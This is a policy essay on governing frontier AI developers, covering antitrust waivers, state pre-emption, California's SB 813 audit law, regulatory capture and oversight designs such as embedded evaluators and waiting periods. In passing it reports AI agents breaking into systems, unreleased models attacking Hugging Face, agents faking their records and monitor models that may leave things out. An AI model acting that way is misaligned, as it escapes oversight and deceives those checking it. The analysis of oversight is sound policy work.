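The suit looks weak. Chief executives' praise for an essay does not clearly show that they agreed to do anything, and the plaintiffs must also show that a slowdown harmed them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar case in which Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Claude subscribers would have to prove something similar about AI models that nobody has built.

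But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times the damages. Suppose a court found that a six-month slowdown had made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million people. The damages would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing jointly and sharing information, even when this would clearly do good.

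### What Amodei asked for and what he got

In his September essay, Amodei wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The limits could apply to computing power, kinds of training run, or the use of AI to build better AI. He thought the government should mediate the talks or at least make them possible. Even if it took no part, it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His stated reason was safety, though he added that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

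It is unclear how narrow Amodei meant the waiver to be. Safety conversations can include both one lab warning another about a flaw in software they both use and a discussion of how many chips each may train on next year. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's plan probably needs the broad exemption, because permission to discuss a slowdown would not let companies commit to one.

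OpenAI was less convinced that anyone needed a waiver. Altman wrote that the company did not have to wait for one to begin. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was friendlier and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which both agencies told companies that they could generally share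 technical information about cyber threats. That statement would help a lab pass on a warning but does little to help labs agree on a release date.

The form of any relief matters because a company has more to fear than these two agencies:

| Form of relief | Who grants it | Whom it stops from suing |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Everybody, over the conduct it covers |
| Safe harbour written into a law | Congress | Depends on the law, and only if the company meets its conditions |
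| Guidance, or a letter about one particular plan | The Justice Department or the FTC | Nobody, though the agency will probably keep to it and a court may find it persuasive |

Amodei does not seem to have received any of these so far. The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One of them said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. The EU's chief antitrust enforcer thinks competition in AI reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

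Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and shared warnings. It would be a weak basis for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue and the next administration could reverse it. Lawfare has published a proposal for Congress to copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. Congress would have to broaden that exemption considerably to cover agreements on the pace of development.

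### Displacing state laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject or forbid states to make any, which is called pre-emption. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan, in which it counted 781 state AI bills and asked for relief from them. In return, companies would enter a voluntary partnership with the federal government. OpenAI argued that companies needed freedom to innovate and that burdensome state laws on American companies would help China compete.

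By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed federal pre-emption of state laws in June 2026 unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing. He wanted any pre-emption to be "surgical", so that states could still regulate matters such as child safety. By November, citing the urgency of the danger, he wanted to leave more to the states. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

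California requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a ceiling on state requirements, New York would lose its faster deadline. As a floor, the same deadline would let New York keep its 72 hours and give states with no law a 15-day deadline.

OpenAI's position has also changed since 2025. In September 2026, Altman welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements", which is far from a voluntary partnership. But "consistent" could describe either a high federal floor that made most state laws unnecessary or a low ceiling that abolished them.

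There is a decent case for a single rulebook, since fifty different reporting forms would take up time that engineers could spend looking for security flaws. But only a few states now have serious laws on frontier AI, and a developer can usually satisfy them all by following the strictest. Most of the 781 bills OpenAI cited were only proposals, and the great majority of proposed bills never become law.

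Vague wording could also do damage. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried at the last minute to add pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Exempting "generally applicable" state laws is one way to soften such a proposal, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) found no court decisions that do much to clarify what this would mean for AI. A state might have to wait years to learn whether it could still enforce its law, and a developer could build several generations of models in the meantime.

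If companies get pre-emption of state laws in return for federal oversight, it also matters which comes first. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of one frontier developer's policy blueprint, found that the blueprint described pre-emption much more fully than the methods for measuring whether models are safe. Congress could override state laws in a day, but a new federal inspectorate might need years to hire its staff. A cautious legislator would keep the state laws until the inspectors had started work.

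### Liability and the signed text of SB 813

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have applied a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. To win, the victim would have needed evidence strong enough to overcome that presumption.

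A legislator might support this in order to reward companies that accept outside checks. But it could also make them less careful. Take a developer with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage and having to pay for all of it, an expected cost of $100 million. It would gladly spend $70 million on a precaution that removed the danger. If certification halved its chance of losing in court, the expected cost would fall to $50 million, and the precaution would no longer be worth buying. The certifier would then have to insist on it. (These figures are invented.)

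Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version, without the presumption, on 9 September 2026. Under the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. A company is not liable merely because it failed to meet one of the standards. The state designates expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, but does not certify developers or models, and no developer has to hire an auditor.

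SB 813 therefore gives a developer no immunity, only evidence it can show a jury. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, calls the wording unclear but says courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could equally count against the company. If the auditor had warned of a flaw and the developer released the model anyway, the victim's lawyer would want the jury to hear about the warning.

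Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. The legislators behind both laws gave safety as their reason. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*.

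Amodei has since rejected the kind of protection that California dropped. In the November essay, he wrote that obeying AI regulations should not shield a company from liability, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under that standard, victims would get nothing if a company took reasonable care and its model caused a disaster anyway. American law already applies the same standard to most accidents, so AI developers would get no special exemption.

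### Why a company might ask for rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and usually get the kind that suits them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules or the regulators meant to restrain it. Stigler expected industries to seek subsidies, help with fixing prices, measures against substitute products and, above all, barriers to new competitors. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline since Congress created it in 1938.

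Regulatory capture is possible because a rule can matter a great deal to a few companies and very little to everyone else. Suppose a rule costs 200 million customers $5 each and gives five companies $200 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists to support it, but hardly any customers will lobby against it to save $5.

A company can thus benefit from asking for rules as well as from asking for freedom. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused Silicon Valley's established companies of trying to shape the rules in this way, and said a small group of them should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

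In an article written days after Trump and the companies announced the White House Accord, Lina Khan accused Amodei of wanting AI companies to police themselves while the government gave them an exemption. She compared this with Meta, which set up its own oversight from about 2018 and, as later trials revealed, concealed evidence that its products were harming children. She would rather the government enforce existing laws, require testing, set up independent supervision and break up the largest AI companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse".

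Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei means what he writes. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Amodei's plan as a series of proposals "that all benefit Anthropic". Amodei wants governments to make other companies adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic has already introduced, which would cost its rivals more than it cost Anthropic. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

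Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, likewise accepts that many people in the industry sincerely fear AI. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable because cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, keep improving. Mozilla estimated in a September report that these models were just over four months behind the leading closed ones.

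If the leading American developers slowed down and the makers of open-weight models did not, the leading developers would lose customers, so a slowdown alone would not work well as a cartel. It would be much more profitable if the government also kept the cheaper models out of the market. Legislators should therefore consider all of a company's requests together, as Ferguson did, instead of judging the waiver alone.

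Khan is not quite fair to Amodei. He asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and by November he wanted binding federal law in addition to existing liability law. Her charge fits the Accord better, because the companies that signed it choose their own auditors.

The best reply to all these critics is that a rule can be good even if its supporters profit from it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the replacements, but the limits worked, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

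Amodei could add that the rules he proposes would also bind Anthropic. Karpf would answer that a company gives up little when it accepts a duty to do what it already does. But the company does give up the right to stop doing it. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy, which it could not have done with a statute.

The companies' past behaviour gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed. The AI Now Institute complains in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that Anthropic first opposed the bill, and then told Newsom only that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The bill had flaws, and a company can support regulation without supporting every draft of it. Still, a company risks little by supporting binding rules in general when no legislature is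 about to pass one.

### Four questions for any such request

Legislators can't know a founder's motives, but they can ask who the exemption he wants would cover, who would verify that the companies keep their side of the bargain, who could block the companies' actions, and who would pay the verifier. The answers for the antitrust exemption are mostly discouraging, though Congress could improve every one of them.

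The waiver would cover frontier companies in democratic countries, presumably including the four whose leaders backed the idea in September. It might also affect companies outside the agreement, such as Cohere. If the four agreed that nobody should release a model above a certain ability without a particular test, customers and regulators might soon expect that test from Cohere as well, even if only the largest companies could afford it. A waiver that listed the permitted topics, and left out prices, customers and wages, would be much safer than one for "safety" in general.

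Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that each company slows down, and they would be well placed to see what its computers are doing. Somebody must also check that the companies' talks stay on safety, which is a job for a competition lawyer rather than an expert on training runs. Amodei thought the government did not need to take part in the talks, but executives who meet every month to discuss how fast to work will be tempted to discuss other things, so it would be wiser for an official to attend and keep a record.

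Courts can currently block an agreement between competitors if the Justice Department, the FTC, a state or an injured customer brings a case. An exemption would remove that power for the conduct it covered. Congress could preserve some power to block agreements by requiring the companies to submit each one to an agency that could reject it within, say, 30 days, and by making the exemption expire with the agreement.

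The agency would also need authority over agreements that did too little for safety. Antitrust officials look for companies that restrict themselves too much. If four developers agreed to settle for a weak safety test and not to embarrass one another by doing more, the public would be worse off than if they had competed on safety. An agency that looked only for reduced output might approve the deal.

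Karpf is most persuasive on the verifier's pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside those employees and does similar work for a fifth of the money will sooner or later apply to join them, and may not want to annoy a future employer. If the company pays evaluators enough to keep them, they depend on the company they are checking. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

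California's SB 813 partly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. The company may pay a normal market rate, but not on terms that depend on the result. This prevents open bribery, but auditors may still be influenced by the wish to be hired again. The METR and Redwood investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no payment from OpenAI, which leaves less room for a conflict of interest, but few organisations could afford to keep staff inside every frontier developer without charging for it.

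A government could instead charge all the covered companies a fee to hire the evaluators itself, so that no company could reward or dismiss its own evaluators. Developers might resist this if Congress proposed it without the waiver that Amodei and the others want. But only the government can give that waiver, and Congress could make the fee one of the conditions for receiving it.

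## Combining speed with outside control

A government that hired its own evaluators would still have to decide what they could do about a dangerous model and how long the developer had to wait for their review. Giving evaluators more power does not always cause more delay. An official can read a company's safety records for years without delaying a release, while a reviewer who cannot block a release will still delay it if the developer has to wait for the review.

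Most proposals use one or more of five designs:

| Design | What the overseer can do | Delay for the developer | What still depends on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a deadline | Test the model and report the result | Until the review or the deadline, whichever comes first | Whether to release a model that does badly |
| Agency with power to block | Fine the developer, stop a release or restrict a model already on sale | As long as the evaluation takes, and longer if the model fails | Much of the evidence |
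| Embedded evaluators | Read internal records, question staff and publish findings | Almost none | Access, redactions and any change of course |
| Private evaluators licensed by government | Test the model and report | As long as the tests take | Choosing and paying the evaluator, unless the law says otherwise |
| Waiting period | Check that the company waits, and perhaps extend the wait | Weeks or months, but only for some uses of the model | Which models count as new, and what staff do with them |

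### A review with a deadline

In 2025 OpenAI asked for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, but by June 2026 it wanted a compulsory review. Its blueprint for a federal law would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI is a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with their developers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline.

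A deadline answers the complaint about slow regulators, because no official can hold up a model by doing nothing. But if the regulator is understaffed, it also lets models through unchecked. Suppose CAISI could finish ten reviews a year and five developers each released four models. Half of the models would go on sale before CAISI had finished checking them, and a developer with a doubtful model could release it in a busy month. Drug reviewers have deadlines too, but a drug stays off the market until they approve it.

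A finished review could do some good even without a power to block. If CAISI published a bad result, that would warn customers and give an injured person's lawyer useful evidence. OpenAI also proposed that developers remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, but it stated this as a single principle and left others to turn it into a legal standard.

CAISI would also need tests that do not exist yet, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods together with the companies it would be measuring. If Congress sets a review deadline before the reviewers have a test, the deadline will usually pass before they can complete the review.

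The Institute for Security and Technology notes that only about five frontier labs exist, so government staff might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Hiring those staff before the law took effect would make the deadline much less risky. Congress could also let CAISI ask a judge for more time when early results look alarming.

### A power to block

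Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*. Anthropic suggested licensing evaluators rather than models, and offered several "possible approaches" to blocking or deterring dangerous releases. It stopped short of a strict licensing system, in which a developer needs an agency's approval to release a model, because it also feared heavy-handed regulators. In an essay published with the framework, Amodei wrote more firmly that the government should have the power to block or deter the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

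In Anthropic's version, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- Its evaluator is unqualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

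The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already on sale. If a review was not finished in time, OpenAI's plan would therefore let the developer go ahead, while Anthropic's would give the agency a reason to stop it.

Anthropic's proposed law would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, could qualify through its research spending.

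The risk to watch for is political control of the regulator. A government in dispute with a developer, as the Pentagon is with Anthropic, could use a safety agency to keep that developer's models off the market. As one safeguard, the framework would require the agency to go to court for any penalty. The agency could act first in an emergency, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set time. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

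Another option is to let the agency punish only the listed violations and bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would protect developers from a hostile official, but it would make the agency depend on other people's findings. If intelligence officers found that a model had a hidden loyalty its developer and evaluator had both missed, the agency could not block the model on that evidence alone. Requiring a judge's approval seems a better protection, because a judge can consider new evidence.

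### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained why the company was giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions. They should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

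The first embedded evaluators were six METR employees. Anthropic gave them computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

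Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, does narrow investigations and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. METR produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under similar older terms, which let Anthropic veto or redact the review. To its credit, Anthropic did neither, but a company is most tempted to use a veto when the findings are bad.

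METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's assessment of the risks from automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. METR could only publish its criticism, whereas an overseer with the power to block could have made Anthropic redo the assessment before going further.

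### What Anthropic removed

In November METR published a second investigation, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, particularly to unreleased models that Anthropic used internally.

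But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers therefore learned that METR saw no serious bottleneck, but they could not check its reasoning.

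Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He added that this project had begun well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from them, so it does not show how the new terms will work.

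McCandlish's reason is a good one, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. CNA, citing Reuters, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. When it examined OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that the company file a complete version confidentially with a regulator and that someone else settle disputes about what the public may see.

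The report may have influenced Anthropic anyway. Less than four weeks later, the company announced that it would wait before using new models to improve their successors. Its leaders may have already planned this, but the published finding that AI was driving the acceleration made it harder for them to do nothing.

### Lessons from bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks the bank comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them.

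He is probably right about the numbers. Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins by its agents. If six evaluators each read 100 transcripts every working day, 100 million would take them more than 600 years. They will have to read a small sample or use AI models to read the transcripts, and those models may deliberately leave things out.

Even a large team of examiners can miss a disaster. JPMorgan had about 65 resident federal examiners in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information from the examiners, who had also overlooked warning signs they did receive. Supervisors did identify problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved warnings when it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not forced the bank to act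 quickly enough.

Bank examiners can usually order a bank to change what it does, which METR cannot do at Anthropic. But American examiners must keep most of their findings secret, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not know about the 31 warnings. An evaluator who can publish but not give orders has influence only if someone who can give orders reads the report.

### Private evaluators with a government licence

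A government that cannot hire enough experts could license private organisations to test models and inspect those organisations itself. Amodei suggested this "regulatory markets" approach in June as an alternative to a government testing agency. Private evaluators could pay better than the civil service and compete to develop better tests. Officials would supervise a few evaluators instead of examining every model.

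The evaluators could also compete to be lenient. Credit rating agencies register with the American government and receive most of their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its highest rating in 2006.

Anthropic's framework addresses "evaluator shopping". The government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random. Money could come from a common industry fund, and evaluators might have to wait before taking a job at a company they had judged.

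Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a similar remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

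This is encouraging evidence for random assignment and common funding, but pollution is easier to audit than AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and see whether the first one lied, whereas there is no comparable way to measure the chance that a model will deceive its developer next year. An AI evaluator can therefore more easily be lenient without being caught. The government could at least repeat a sample of the tests that give clear results.

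### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei defines full recursive self-improvement as models building their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it. In November he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

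Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The rule covers only research meant to improve capabilities, so safety researchers can use the new model immediately.

The length of the wait determines what evaluators can do. METR spent 77 days investigating how AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. A study like that would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Two weeks is enough for something like the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack, though the investigators complained of having too much to read.

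The waits could also overlap. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. With a 90-day wait, the second model would probably have been ready before the company could use the first for research, and evaluators would have had to study several models at once.

### What a wait costs

Suppose that capability, measured for example by the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every four months, or about 122 days. In *d* days it grows by a factor of:

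2^(*d* / 122)

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, so the table also shows what happens if AI starts to improve twice as fast.

| Wait | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.08 times | 1.17 times |
| 60 days | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

At the slower rate, a lab whose best model could handle a ten-hour task would normally, 60 days later, have one that could handle a 14-hour task. If the lab shut down completely for those 60 days, it would give up that improvement.

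A waiting period sets the lab back less than this because work continues. Its researchers can keep designing and training the next model with help from the previous one, and they can use the new model for safety work. The proposed wait also lets the company sell the new model. If research continued at 80% of full speed, a 60-day wait would set the lab back by 12 days, and the lab would forgo growth by a factor of about 1.07 instead of 1.4.

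These figures are for one wait, and every significantly better model would start another. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a simulation by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day rule would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day rule by 37. The totals are fairly small because research continues during each wait with a model only slightly behind the newest one.

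Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The two analyses agree reasonably well, but they rely on the same group's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. That delay was the strongest example of self-restraint in 2026, but it seems to have slowed AI progress much less than a permanent two-week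 rule would.

A delay of 126 days, about a third of a year, is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. A waiting period this short is a poor way to achieve a large slowdown, but it also disrupts a company so little that the company could hardly claim waiting would ruin it.

How much a delay would hurt the United States also depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day rule delayed all the American labs by 126 days and Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay would use up about 70% of a six-month lead, or about a third of a 12-month one. The real loss would probably be smaller, since Chinese developers would have less to copy.

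A company could evade a waiting period by improving its model in small steps and claiming that none was "significantly" better than the last. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumption that it would apply to every improvement. The exemption for safety work needs monitoring too, because research on making a model obey instructions can also make it more capable. Outsiders can't see which model is helping with which project, so this design needs evaluators inside the company.

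### Amodei's five principles

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei combined most of these designs in an outline for a law with five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test frontier models.
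3. Every frontier company must accept embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access.
4. A waiting period must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government must pace the frontier, for example by stopping companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

He also wants the government to be able to block commercial releases and internal training or use if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Anthropic's June framework focused on models that companies put into use. The wider power would cover unreleased research models like those that attacked Hugging Face, but officials would have to know about such a model to stop it.

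### The charge that they are too weak

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared the AI race to driving towards a cliff, where the driver should "hit the brakes", not just slow down.

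A pause would be easier to check than a safety standard in one respect, because inspectors can tell whether a large training run is under way more easily than they can judge whether a finished model is safe. The permanent ban would be harder to apply, because somebody would have to decide when a model had surpassed people, and existing models already surpass people in some subjects but make silly mistakes in others. Sanders and Casar would therefore still need expert inspectors, and neither measure would bind China.

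Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, objects that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The modelled delays support him on the waiting period. The fifth principle could slow AI much more if a government set strict thresholds, but Amodei has only outlined it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that thresholds would work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict what a model might do. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their colleague Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. He still supports giving the government power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting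 companies to weigh the risks for everyone else.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises the philosophical objection in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to an AI nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay that AI by 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Anyone who shares his estimate of the danger will find it hard to disagree, but Amodei believes the risks can be made very small.

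Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for the principles. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. If he is right about the draft, it was much weaker than what Amodei proposed a month later.

### The charge that they give officials too much power

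Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes the opposite complaint. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out everyone else.

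This is partly unfair. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and Anthropic's June framework sets out several ways to restrain the agency. But the framework leaves legislators free to choose among those restraints, and the hardest decisions would still involve judgment. If one expert puts a model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 5%, an official who wants to help or hurt the developer can choose the expert whose estimate suits that aim.

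Political control can also make a regulator too lenient. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and may pass an AI law, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coldly. If the president disliked the law, he might appoint an agency head who never used the agency's power to block. Congress could reduce that risk by letting states or injured people sue when the agency does nothing.

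### If the company or the government is dishonest

A waiting period would be the easiest rule for a dishonest company to break, because research by a new model looks much like research by an old one. Embedded evaluators could catch violations if they had complete records, but a company could fake its records, as some of OpenAI's agents faked theirs. Private interviews with staff, which METR has asked for, would help, because altering a log is easier than keeping hundreds of employees quiet. Anthropic's framework would also bar companies from punishing employees who report dangers in good faith.

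An agency that judges only a company's own reports can be misled by them as easily as any other reader. Reviews in which officials run their own tests depend less on the company's honesty, but the company might submit a tamer version of its model than the one it uses, so evaluators would have to confirm that the two were the same. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would stop the company from choosing or paying a friendly one.

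OpenAI's deadline protects against a dishonest government, because officials cannot stop a model by stalling or inventing faults. An agency with the power to block models could do both, so giving it that power is safe only where independent judges can quickly overrule it. Officials could also withdraw an evaluator's licence for criticising a company they favour, or keep extending the waiting period for a company they dislike. A legal maximum wait, the same for every company, would prevent endless extensions.

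Evaluators from a non-profit are harder for officials to misuse, provided the evaluators publish their findings instead of handing them to one powerful person. They would matter most if a company and a government deceived the public together, for example by building AI systems that secretly obeyed the president. The evaluators might still raise the alarm if they could publish without permission, but they would be little use if either the company or the government could silence them. The European Commission might also raise the alarm, since it can inspect models sold in the EU and does not answer to Washington.
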